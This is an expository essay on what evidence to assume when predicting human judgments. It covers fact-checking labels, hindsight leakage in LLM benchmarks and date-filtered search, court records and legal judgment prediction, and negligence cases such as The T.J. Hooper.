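The label "not enough evidence" describes a claim together with a body of evidence, so adding a page to the evidence can change the label without changing whether the claim is true. AVeriTeC's instructions cover three cases in which the annotator finds nothing that directly contradicts the claim.

The first claim is that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator finds no earlier one, but records of an old curfew might never have been put online, so the label is "not enough evidence". The second claim is that Shakira is Canadian. Much has been published about her and none of it connects her with Canada, so the label is "refuted". The third claim is that the Indian government has announced an internet shutdown. An annotator who could read the official channels and found no announcement could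 label the claim "refuted". But those channels don't publish in English, so an annotator who reads only English should choose "not enough evidence".

The reasoning behind all three is Bayesian. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and that a search never finds support for a false claim. If the search would have found support for a true claim 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

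0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 4.8%.

If the search would have found support only 30% of the time, the chance that the claim is true falls only to 41%. The annotator finds nothing in both cases, but the right verdict depends on how good the search was. In the Indian case, that depends on which languages the searcher reads.

A model can learn to use the label "not enough information" without learning to recognise when relevant evidence doesn't settle a claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on scientific claims in which every "not enough information" example had a fixed marker in place of evidence. The model identified such examples perfectly. They then tested it on 54 examples in which human annotators had confirmed that the text was on topic but didn't settle the claim. The model recognised none of them, and called the claims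 supported or refuted with high confidence. After training on passages that closely resembled the claim but didn't settle it, the model recognised 69%. A predictor of people's judgments that was trained on searches that found nothing could similarly assume that anyone who has read something relevant has made up their mind.

A claim's label can also change with the date. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. According to the paper, Facebook treated this as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it. It allowed them again on 27 May 2021, because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention (though a virus can leak from a laboratory without anybody having manufactured it). Facebook had moved the claim from something like "refuted" to something like "not enough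 evidence", without endorsing it.

A person who rejected the claim in April 2020 after a proper search might have judged well on the evidence available then, but the verdict counts as an error if the label comes from 2021. A model tested on the claim today can get the answer either by reasoning from what people could read in April 2020 or by recalling how the argument went afterwards, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two.

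### Counter-evidence that doesn't exist yet

A date limit works best when the evidence against a false claim is older than the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that it often isn't. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images or scam websites, then worked out how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75.

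| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicted it outright | 20 |
| Evidence against the claimant's reasoning or reading of a source | 35 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Pointing out that no trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation worked only because the fact-checker knew where the claim had come from. One false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the rumour started, nobody had published an article saying that vaccine production wouldn't kill these sharks, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers traced the claim to the belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showed that the belief was wrong.

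A system that searches using only the words of the claim has trouble repeating this. It may find a page about squalene, but the page refutes the claim only if the claim depends on squalene, and the page can't establish that. Glockner and colleagues call this circular, because the system would have to know the claim was false to recognise the evidence against it.

The fact-check then supplies the missing counter-evidence, and other sites repeat it. MultiFC, an older dataset, pairs claims with search results from any date. Glockner and colleagues searched this evidence for telltale patterns in web addresses and wording, and found leaks for 69.7% of the dataset's 16,244 misinformation claims. Hand checks suggest that the search missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, and correcting for both errors raises the figure to roughly 77%. A model they trained on the PolitiFact claims scored 59% when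 the evidence contained a detected leak and 26% when it didn't.

Their sample is small and comes from two American organisations, and choosing a single main strategy for each claim sometimes required judgment. Even if the proportions are quite inaccurate, a strict date limit should turn many "refuted" labels into "not enough evidence". Yet 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are labelled "refuted". This figure doesn't answer the objection, because the collectors had read the fact-checks and could connect sharks to squalene.

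AVeriTeC records who made each claim, so a searcher can ask what the claimant was relying on. Designers could go further and count the original post, with its links and surrounding conversation, as part of the findable evidence, since a person who sees the post has that context.

To predict a person's judgment, a model should set the evidence cutoff at the date on which the person deliberates. Somebody who reads the shark claim on the day it appears can't find a fact-check of it, but somebody who reads it two months later probably can, near the top of the search results. A cutoff at the date of the claim would remove the page most likely to decide the second reader's verdict. AVeriTeC uses the date of the claim because it simulates the first person to fact-check it.

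### How much later evidence got into AVeriTeC

Hindsight leakage is the use of information that did not exist, or was not public, at the time of the judgment. Schlichtkrull and colleagues knew that their date limit would not prevent all of it, because the limit relies on Google's estimate of when a page appeared, which can be wrong. When annotators couldn't find the date of a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, so news about the claim could come out in the days between the two. In the development set, about 6% of answers came from fact-checking sites despite the rule against citing them, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim earlier.

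In an audit published in October 2026, Lu and Setiawan looked for publication dates in web addresses and page metadata for 5,565 answers to claims labelled supported or refuted. Only 2,232 answers had a date they trusted, and 419 of those dates (18.8%) were later than the claim. The other answers had no date, or only the date an archive saved a copy, which can be years after the page was published. Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample of the dates by hand.

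They then asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, to judge 2,513 claims, first with only the evidence they could date to before each claim and then with all the evidence.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence | Accuracy with all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| With some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
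| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

Most of the 6.3-point gap comes from missing evidence rather than hindsight. The model got no evidence in the first condition for 54% of the claims, and these claims account for about 4.9 of the 6.3 points. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points in the middle row as an upper bound on strict hindsight, because the model had evidence in both conditions there. Even that comparison removes undated pages along with late ones. The bound applies only to the middle row, since late pages may have revealed some answers in the top row too.

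Lu and Setiawan had dropped every claim labelled "not enough evidence", so a model given no evidence still had to label the claim supported or refuted. The evidence was also the collectors' own, so if a collector relied on a page published after the claim, the label depends on that page. Removing the page but keeping the label then makes the model look worse for following the date limit. Some of AVeriTeC's labels would probably change if annotators judged the claims again without the late pages, but nobody has yet asked them to.

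The same test showed almost no gap on QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims. Only about 4% of its evidence was published after the claim, and for 70% of claims the model received the same top five pages whether or not later evidence was excluded. The effect of hindsight evidently depends on how a dataset gathers its pages.

### What the model already remembers

Removing pages published after the claim doesn't remove facts the model learned in training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put the most recent claims in the test set, so that a model trained on older text couldn't have read about them. That worked for a while, but the test claims end in December 2021, and current models are trained on text from well after that.

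Lu and Setiawan tested whether Qwen3-14B was relying on memory. They asked it about 2,554 claims without giving it any evidence, then replaced people, places, dates and other names with placeholders and asked again. The model identified 42% of the supported claims as supported when the names were visible, but only 13% when they were hidden. Its confidence in one supported claim, that the rapper Kanye West was running for president in 2020, fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

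Without names, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model called nearly every claim false and most claims in the dataset are false.

Blanking out names makes claims harder for anybody to judge, so Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before nearly all of the claims. Its recognition of supported claims rose from 39% to 69% when the names were blanked out. They conclude that most of Qwen's drop occurred because the blanks kept it from using remembered outcomes. However, GPT-2-XL is a poor control, because even with the names visible it did worse than a rule that always answers "refuted".

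A second comparison is more persuasive. Hiding names lowered Qwen's confidence by 0.28 on true claims but only 0.09 on false ones, as one would expect if the names triggered memorized information about the actual outcomes. GPT-2-XL's confidence changed by nearly the same amount on true and false claims. Some of the information the names triggered may still have been fair to use, since a careful reader in 2020 also knew who Kanye West was. The test can't separate that kind of background from information about what happened after the claim.

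Developers often check whether a model has memorised outcomes by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can mislead. They gave five leading models forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions and failed the check, because models know more about the world just after their training ends than about the world a year later.

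Zhang and Stadie prove that scoring data alone, however much there is, cannot separate this effect from leakage. One can test for leakage by looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training stopped earlier. They checked five models with suspicious-looking gaps this way and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, although they could have missed small leaks.

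Small leaks matter more than one might expect. Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would give probability P₀ to an event, and a partial memory moves it a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome Y:

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY.

If remembering the outcome moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the squared error is (1 − w)² times what it would have been. Suppose the event happened and the forecast without leakage was 0.4, for an error of 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway, to 0.7, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.09. Because the reduction is proportional to the original error, leakage inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people at the time, which are also the cases where a considered verdict is furthest from the truth.

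### How later facts get past a date filter

AVeriTeC's leaks came through pages that human annotators had chosen. A predictor with its own search tool reads far more pages, usually with the same kind of date filter. *ClaimCheck* (2025), for instance, describes a fact-checking system that searches only for documents dated before the claim, to keep out later coverage and the fact-check itself.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well such filters work. They took 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For each question, they collected about 100 pages through Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model rated every page from 0, for no useful later information, to 4, for revealing the answer.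 Its ratings matched human ratings exactly on 76% of a sample, and most of the others differed by one point.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with some later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The later information got in by four routes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, so it passed a filter set to November 2021. Its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
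- **Related articles.** A 2016 story about North Korea contained nothing new itself, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war. A model asked whether there would be a war by 2024 could work out the answer.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update also mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

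The missing-events route uses the same inference as the Shakira case. If a source would have mentioned an event but doesn't, the event probably didn't happen. A program that scans pages for recent dates or facts could easily miss this evidence, because it consists of what the page leaves out.

Leakage was more common for older questions. On Google, about 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because site owners had had less time since then to update their pages. Rerunning a dataset's date-filtered searches later is therefore likely to produce more leakage.

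El Lahib and colleagues tested how leaks affect forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's cutoff. With leak-free pages, the model's mean squared error was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With only pages that contained major leaks, the error was 0.108. This is close to a worst case, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave away the answer, and the model read about five leaky pages per question without the dozens of others that a normal search would have included.

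Such a leak at least helps a forecaster get the right answer, but it may lead a model that predicts people to attribute to the deliberator a confidence that nobody could have had at the time, much as Clairvoyant did with the volunteers.

### Content filters and frozen snapshots

A second model can read each search result and remove those that mention anything later than the cutoff. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added such a filter to date-limited search. The filtering model is given the result and the cutoff date but not the question, so it can't remove a page merely for pointing to the right answer. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 contained information from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 of the remaining results.

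However, the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results, and some of those it removed were harmless, such as published schedules and speculation about the future. The table gives four models' scores out of 100 on the same 300 forecasting questions.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
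| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Filtered search still added 11 to 19 points, so legitimate evidence helped considerably. Removing the filter added another 13 to 16 points. Ma and colleagues don't attribute all of that second gain to leakage, because the filter removed more than leaked pages. If the target assumes findable evidence, a filter is too loose when it admits pages that nobody could have read at the time, and too strict when it removes pages that a competent searcher would have found.

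Another approach is to check the model's reasoning instead of the documents it reads. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into single statements, looked up when each became public, and estimated how much each one moved the forecast. They tested questions that had resolved after the models' training cutoffs, so later information couldn't have come from memory. With ordinary date-limited search, 17% to 19% of the forecasts' weight still rested on later information. Their remedy discards late statements, searches again, and lets the model forecast only from statements that pass, which reduced that share to between 3% and 4%. On a separate set of older questions, the checking lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The method depends on the explanation reflecting what moved the forecast, but a model can use a fact that it never writes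 down.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots, which are copies of web pages saved at a known time, although they didn't test any. *FutureSim* (2026) uses a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles and releases them to the model day by day, with the live web switched off. Because a saved article can't change, for example by gaining a new sidebar, most of the ways later information gets past a date filter disappear. *LEAP* (2026) reports that an audit of its own saved evidence found no late pages and no suspected leaks. The audit compared timestamps and searched for telltale phrases, so it could have missed leaks from a wrong timestamp or a revealing omission.

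A snapshot has the opposite weakness to a live search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a model can research only what the snapshot's creators chose to collect, even if they left out relevant material. A searcher in 2021 might have opened a local newspaper, a court filing or an obscure PDF that nobody saved. If the collection lacks these sources, a label of "not enough evidence" may reflect gaps in the collection more than a lack of evidence available at the time. The paper's own environment combines an archive with the live web and limits both to material published before the forecast date. This gives the model more sources to search, but again depends on getting the dates right.

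To predict people's judgments, a model also needs the order in which search results appeared at the time. El Lahib and colleagues describe a snapshot system that shows only saved pages but ranks them with today's Google, which reflects what has turned out to be important since. A web page might have been on the sixth page of results in 2021, too far down for any of Roitero and colleagues' crowd workers to have chosen it, and rank first now. The snapshot would correctly show that it existed, but a predictor that relied on today's ranking would overestimate how many people would have read it.

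## Court decisions and the record before the judge

Reconstructing what a web searcher could have read in 2021 takes guesswork. The evidence at a trial is easier to reconstruct, because rules determine which evidence a decision may rest on, and the court keeps a file of it. This file, called the record, contains the parties' written claims, the testimony, the exhibits and the judge's rulings so far.

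### What a judge or jury may use

Evidence can be true and relevant and still be inadmissible. Judges exclude some second-hand statements because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. They also exclude confessions that police obtained by threats, and can exclude evidence that would prejudice a jury much more than inform it.

Excluded evidence complicates the seen-evidence target. A judge sitting without a jury may have to read a confession to decide whether to exclude it and, if they exclude it, must then decide the case as if it didn't exist. Designers who want to predict what judges actually do should allow for some influence from the excluded confession. If they want to predict the lawful decision instead, they should leave the confession out and treat E_seen as the evidence the judge admitted.

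Judges may look up the law but generally not the facts of a case. Under the American Bar Association's model code, judges must "consider only the evidence presented", plus facts that are generally known and beyond reasonable dispute. According to ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?*, the ban covers questions such as who did what, when and with what motive. The American Judicature Society (2012) noted that a comment added to the code in 2007 extends the ban to electronic sources. The main reason for the ban is fairness, since the parties can't challenge evidence they don't know the judge has read.

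Jurors work under the same restriction. American judges routinely instruct them not to research the case, and a juror who does so can cause a mistrial. In England and Wales, such research by a juror has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

### A dashcam clip that nobody brought to court

Suppose Nadia, a cyclist, sues a van driver who hit her at a junction. She says the van went through a red light, the driver says the light was green, and there are no other witnesses. A predictor with web search finds a dashcam clip of the van crossing on red, posted on a neighbourhood forum. Neither side's lawyer found it. The judge could look up the time of sunset that day, because nobody could reasonably dispute it, but can't search for the clip.

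Say the judge would find for Nadia with probability 0.4 on the record, and 0.95 if the clip were part of it. Findable evidence needs a different searcher here, because the judge isn't allowed to search. The sensible choice is a competent lawyer for Nadia. If such a lawyer would find the clip and get it admitted 60% of the time, the findable-evidence target is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73.

| Target | Value | Squared error of predicting 0.95 | Squared error of predicting 0.4 |
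|---|---|---|---|
| Seen evidence (the record) | 0.4 | 0.303 | 0 |
| Findable evidence (a competent lawyer's case) | 0.73 | 0.048 | 0.109 |
| Complete information | 0.95 | 0 | 0.303 |

Before the trial, the clip should raise the forecast of the actual verdict a little, because Nadia's lawyer may still find it, but it should have no effect once both sides have finished presenting evidence. If Nadia's lawyer is using the predictor, the best thing the system can do is show her the clip, which would make its forecast of 0.4 out of date.

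If Nadia loses and then finds the clip, she may not be able to use it on appeal. English civil courts still rely on three conditions from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954): the party couldn't have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence, the evidence would probably have had an important influence on the result, and it is apparently credible. The clip meets the last two, but it was on a public forum the whole time, so an appeal court could well refuse to consider it. US federal courts apply a similar diligence test to newly discovered evidence, normally with a one-year limit. English criminal appeals are more flexible, because judges may admit fresh evidence in the interests of justice.

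The diligence condition is a findable-evidence test, closely related to the "should have known" standard in negligence law. Here a court applies it when deciding whether to reopen a case. If Nadia fails it, the original decision stands, even if everybody now knows the light was red.

### Why most studies didn't predict decisions

Researchers call the task of predicting court decisions legal judgment prediction. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on it, published from 2014 to August 2023. Only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for predicting a decision before the court made it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether another three did, because the data were private.

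Most of the other papers gave the model the "facts" section of the published judgment, sometimes with the court's reasoning, and asked it for the outcome of the same case. Some of these papers reported accuracies as high as 99%, while the 12 suitable papers reported between 56% and 79%.

The facts section of a judgment can hint at who won even when it doesn't say so, because a judge writes it after hearing both sides and, usually, after deciding whom to believe. Before Nadia's trial, the papers contain two stories about the traffic light, but the judgment may simply report that the van entered the junction on green. A judge also leaves out whatever didn't matter to the result. If Nadia had sued too late, the judgment would probably give the dates in detail and hardly describe the crash, and a model could learn that judgments full of dates tend to go against the claimant.

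Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe a starker version of the flaw, in which models read text that contains the verdict itself. In the survey's milder account, the facts section usually reveals the outcome only indirectly, which also makes the problem easy to miss. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, set out to use only what is available when a case reaches the Supreme Court of India, but they extracted the facts, arguments and earlier rulings from the court's finished judgments.

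The UK tribunal study, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such wording reveals about the outcome. A language model wrote the study's case summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome, but legal experts still found signs of it in the material for 26% of the test claims. The researchers then picked 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal results, such as "claimant failed to", and trained a model on those phrases alone. It scored 56 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. A model trained on all 5,000 phrases scored 62, and law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 51.

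When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it still scored almost 62. They conclude that judgments contain useful information beyond the giveaways. They may be right, but the list was rough. A language model compiled it, and when two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on only 73%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, and the parties know that name from the start. The judge also chose which facts to include, and deleting phrases doesn't change that selection.

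### The same human rights cases before and after the decision

When the European Court of Human Rights asks a government to respond to a complaint, it often publishes a summary of the applicant's account with questions for the government, sometimes years before it decides the case. One such question was whether cramped prison conditions in Hungary amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues compared these early documents with the facts sections of the final judgments by training the same systems on both, using the same cases. The systems predicted whether the court would find any violation of the human rights convention.

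The table shows the accuracy of one neural network, H-BERT. The second column shows the accuracy of answering "violation" every time, calculated from the number of cases of each kind.

| Year of decision | Always "violation" | Documents from before the decision | Facts in the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 68% | 84% |
| 2019 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 56% |

Systems scored 16 percentage points lower in 2018, and 27 points lower in 2019, when they read earlier documents instead of final judgments. Forecasts from the earlier documents were only seven or eight points better than always guessing a violation. Results for 2016 and 2017 resembled those for 2018. In 2020, systems scored higher with the earlier documents, but every system the team tried did worse than always guessing a violation, whichever documents it read. The researchers looked for a cause but found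 none. Medvedeva and McBride's survey compares the two kinds of document but quotes only the 2019 scores, which show the widest gap.

The final judgments were slightly longer, so Medvedeva and colleagues trimmed them to the length of the earlier documents and retested their simplest system. Its scores hardly fell, and for 2019 they rose. The researchers take this as a sign that the ruling affects how the court writes up the facts.

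They also discuss another explanation. The early summary contains only the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's reply and the court's own investigation, which the judges had when they decided. Accuracy therefore drops both because the predictor lacks evidence the judges had and because it loses clues the judges created by writing up their decision. Trimming the text can't separate these two effects. A fair test of how well a model predicts judgment on a record would give it everything both parties submitted before the judges began to deliberate. Such files are hard to get, although the US Supreme Court publishes most of the filings in its cases.

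The early documents are still the right input for someone who wants a forecast at that stage. JURI SAYS is a website that forecasts this court's decisions. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, says the site's users need to take into account that its predictions rest on only part of what the judges consider. Medvedeva and McBride point out that someone thinking of applying to the court has only their own account, often in their own language, while a law firm has its written submissions. A system should be tested on the documents its users will have, and the most dependable test is to forecast pending cases and wait for the decisions.

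These are all choices about D, the predictor's evidence. They don't change the target, because the judges will decide on their record no matter which documents the user has.

### Predicting which facts the judge will accept

If a model has the parties' evidence but not the judge's findings, it can try to predict the findings first. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 657 Chinese civil cases. In one case, a landlord sued a restaurant for 142,082 yuan in unpaid rent and other charges. The restaurant produced a closure notice and chat messages to show it had left on 31 May, and the landlord produced evidence that it was still there in July. The judge accepted the landlord's date but awarded only 35,752 yuan.

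The researchers compared three ways of predicting whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. A model could predict the decision directly from the list of evidence. It could first write out the facts it expected the judge to find, then use both the evidence and those facts. Or it could use the facts the judge actually found, which a real user wouldn't have. The table shows the average accuracy of four general-purpose models.

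| What the model used | All cases | Defendant submitted evidence | Defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| The judge's facts | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts closed 38.5% of the gap between the first and last rows, but that gap is under four percentage points, so the improvement is only about 1.4 points. It was about half a point in cases where the defendant had submitted evidence, which made the judge more likely to have to choose between two accounts. Two smaller models trained for legal work did worse when they also predicted the facts.

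Even when given the judge's own findings, the models were right only about half the time, while always answering "fully supported" would have been right 39% of the time. Missing facts therefore explain little of the models' error. The models mostly failed at applying the law to the facts, or at guessing the exact award, since a small difference in the amount could turn full support into partial support. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better at both.

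The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 2% of cases when the defendant's evidence came first and in 18% when it came last, close to the actual rate of 17%. The order of evidence may influence judges too, but a model shouldn't add its own order effects when predicting their decisions.

These experiments aren't quite forecasts either, because the researchers extracted the lists of evidence from final judgments and left out cases in which the judge had described the evidence too vaguely. A real litigant would have the contract and the messages themselves, along with documents the judge didn't think worth mentioning.

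The two-step method resembles the sum in the first section, which weights each possible body of evidence by its probability, except that the model commits to one version of the facts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the judge believes the landlord, who wins with probability 0.9 if believed and 0.2 if not. The correct forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, but a model that writes down only the likelier version would predict 0.9. It would do better to write several versions, estimate how likely the judge is to accept each one, and average the resulting forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

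### Forecasting a lawsuit one filing at a time

For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. At each filing, their model used the record so far to estimate how likely the plaintiff was to win, lose or settle.

The model used only what was on the record at that point. It had the type of case, the parties, any rulings so far, the judge, the law firms and a numerical summary of the documents. It also had the results of the most similar earlier cases, all of which had ended before the new one began. The researchers removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

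The model predicted the outcome correctly at 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. A simpler version, without the document summaries, similar cases, judges or law firms, reached 58%. The most useful single input was how often plaintiffs had won similar cases. When the model gave a win more than a 90% chance, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses the figure was 95%. But it gave a win or a loss that high a chance at only about one filing in twenty.

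Forecasts were less certain on average at the latest filings than at the earliest. The study measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is sure of one outcome and about 1.10 when it gives all three the same probability. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 at the earliest filings to 0.88 at the latest. One would expect later forecasts to be more accurate, because the fuller file brings the model's evidence closer to the judge's, but the study doesn't report accuracy by stage.

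This happened because the easy cases had already ended. Among cases with the same total number of filings, forecasts didn't become more certain as the file grew, and average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from beginning to end. The typical forecast was slightly more uncertain than a forecast of 70%, 20% and 10%, which has an entropy of 0.80.

Disputes about business, intellectual property and property were the hardest to predict, as were cases with companies on either side. Injury and other tort cases were the easiest. For the most uncertain cases, the full model did no better than the simple one. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law doesn't settle these cases or whether the deciding information, such as a party's private view of its own chances, is missing from the public file.

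The model also had much less information than the judge. The researchers left out exhibits because they thought exhibits rarely bear on the merits, although in many lawsuits the contracts, photographs and emails are exhibits. They reduced each file to a few numbers and some standard questions. A model that read the whole file might become more certain as the case went on, so the flat line doesn't establish a general limit on prediction.

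A settlement is a bargain between the parties, not a judge's considered verdict, and it depends on their money and patience as well as on the evidence. A designer who wants to predict judges' verdicts would have to drop the settled cases, and the remaining cases would be an unusual sample because the parties chose to keep fighting.

### Correct on the record, wrong about the world

Court labels have another limitation that better data can't remove, which is that a correct ruling may not show what happened. A civil claimant has to show that their account is more likely than not. Suppose that in each of 100 cases like Nadia's, the evidence leaves a 45% chance that the van ran the light, and the judge weighs it perfectly. All 100 van drivers win, although about 45 of them ran the light. The judge made no mistakes, because each ruling means only that the claimant didn't prove their case.

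Outcome data can also be wrong because many parties settle privately and then drop the case, so the court file shows only a dismissal. Lera and colleagues had to count these cases as losses for the plaintiff, even when the plaintiff had been paid. Recorded settlements made up 34% of their sample, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the settlement rate at about two-thirds.

Whether to correct such labels depends on what the prediction is for. If Nadia's lawyer wants to know whether to accept a settlement offer, and the clip is inadmissible, "the driver wins" is the correct label. Changing it to "the driver loses" because of the clip would teach the model that judges know things they aren't allowed to look up. But if the van company wants to know which of its drivers run red lights, it should take the clip into account, and the same label is an error.

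## Negligence and the evidence a person should have had

Nadia's lawyer missed a clip on a public forum, and an appeal court might hold that against Nadia because a diligent lawyer would have found it. Negligence law applies a similar standard outside the courtroom, where someone can be liable for failing to act on a fact they didn't know but should have known. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person should know a fact if somebody of reasonable prudence and intelligence would find it out while carrying out a duty to others. This standard is close to findable evidence, except that the effort required depends on what the person owes to others.

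### Two tugs without a working radio

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. They passed the Delaware breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York, in good weather at about midnight on 8 March. By noon the next day both tows were in a gale off Atlantic City. On 10 March the last barge in each tow sank, after the tugs had taken the crews off.

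The owners of the coal and the barges blamed the tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found nothing wrong with how the two captains had read the weather. The barometer had moved normally up to midnight, and the only bad sign was a ring around the moon. By the time the storm broke, it was too late to turn back. The captains had decided reasonably on the evidence they had seen.

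But a naval station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts on 8 March predicting increasing easterly winds. Neither tug received them. Each captain had brought his own radio, but one was practically useless and the other was a home-made set that barely worked. Four other tugs with three loaded barges had left the same afternoon, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified, and Coxe concluded that the forecasts had brought them in. The captain of the *Hooper* admitted he would "quite likely" have done the same if he had heard the forecast, though he later qualified this. The captain of the *Montrose* said he "certainly" would have.

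This testimony gives two values of J for the same deliberators. They would sail on if they had only the barometer and the sky to go by, but would probably take shelter if they also had the forecast. Coxe also had an unusually good comparison group. He quoted another judge's remark that courts rarely find the "ordinarily prudent man" in the flesh, but this case had several. Their decisions weren't quite independent, though, since two of the three who testified said that seeing other tugs go in had influenced them.

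Coxe held that the owner had a duty to supply working radios, mainly because nearly everybody used them. One captain had put the figure at 90% of coastal tugs. On appeal, in *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld the result but disagreed about the custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. He held the tugs liable anyway, because an adequate set was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. He wrote that common practice can't be the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (reprinted in Whitney, *Case brief*).

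The fault lay in the equipment rather than in the captains' judgment at sea. Neither captain could have heard the forecast on the evening of 8 March, but the company could have bought radios months earlier. So whether someone could have known a fact depends on how far back one looks and whose choices one counts.

### A physician and an unread journal

Philosophers argue about whether neglected evidence also makes a belief less justified. A standard case comes from Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A physician gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, unaware that a recent medical journal article has linked this treatment to severe eye damage. Suppose everything the physician has read supports 90% confidence that the treatment is best, and the article would reduce this to 10%.

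In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Conee hold that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. On this view, the physician's belief is justified, however lazy the physician has been about reading. Hilary Kornblith had argued the opposite in *Justified Belief and Epistemically Responsible Action* (1983), using the example of a headstrong young physicist who is so pleased with his own talk that he doesn't hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist is no longer justified in believing his theory, because he irresponsibly ignored the objection.

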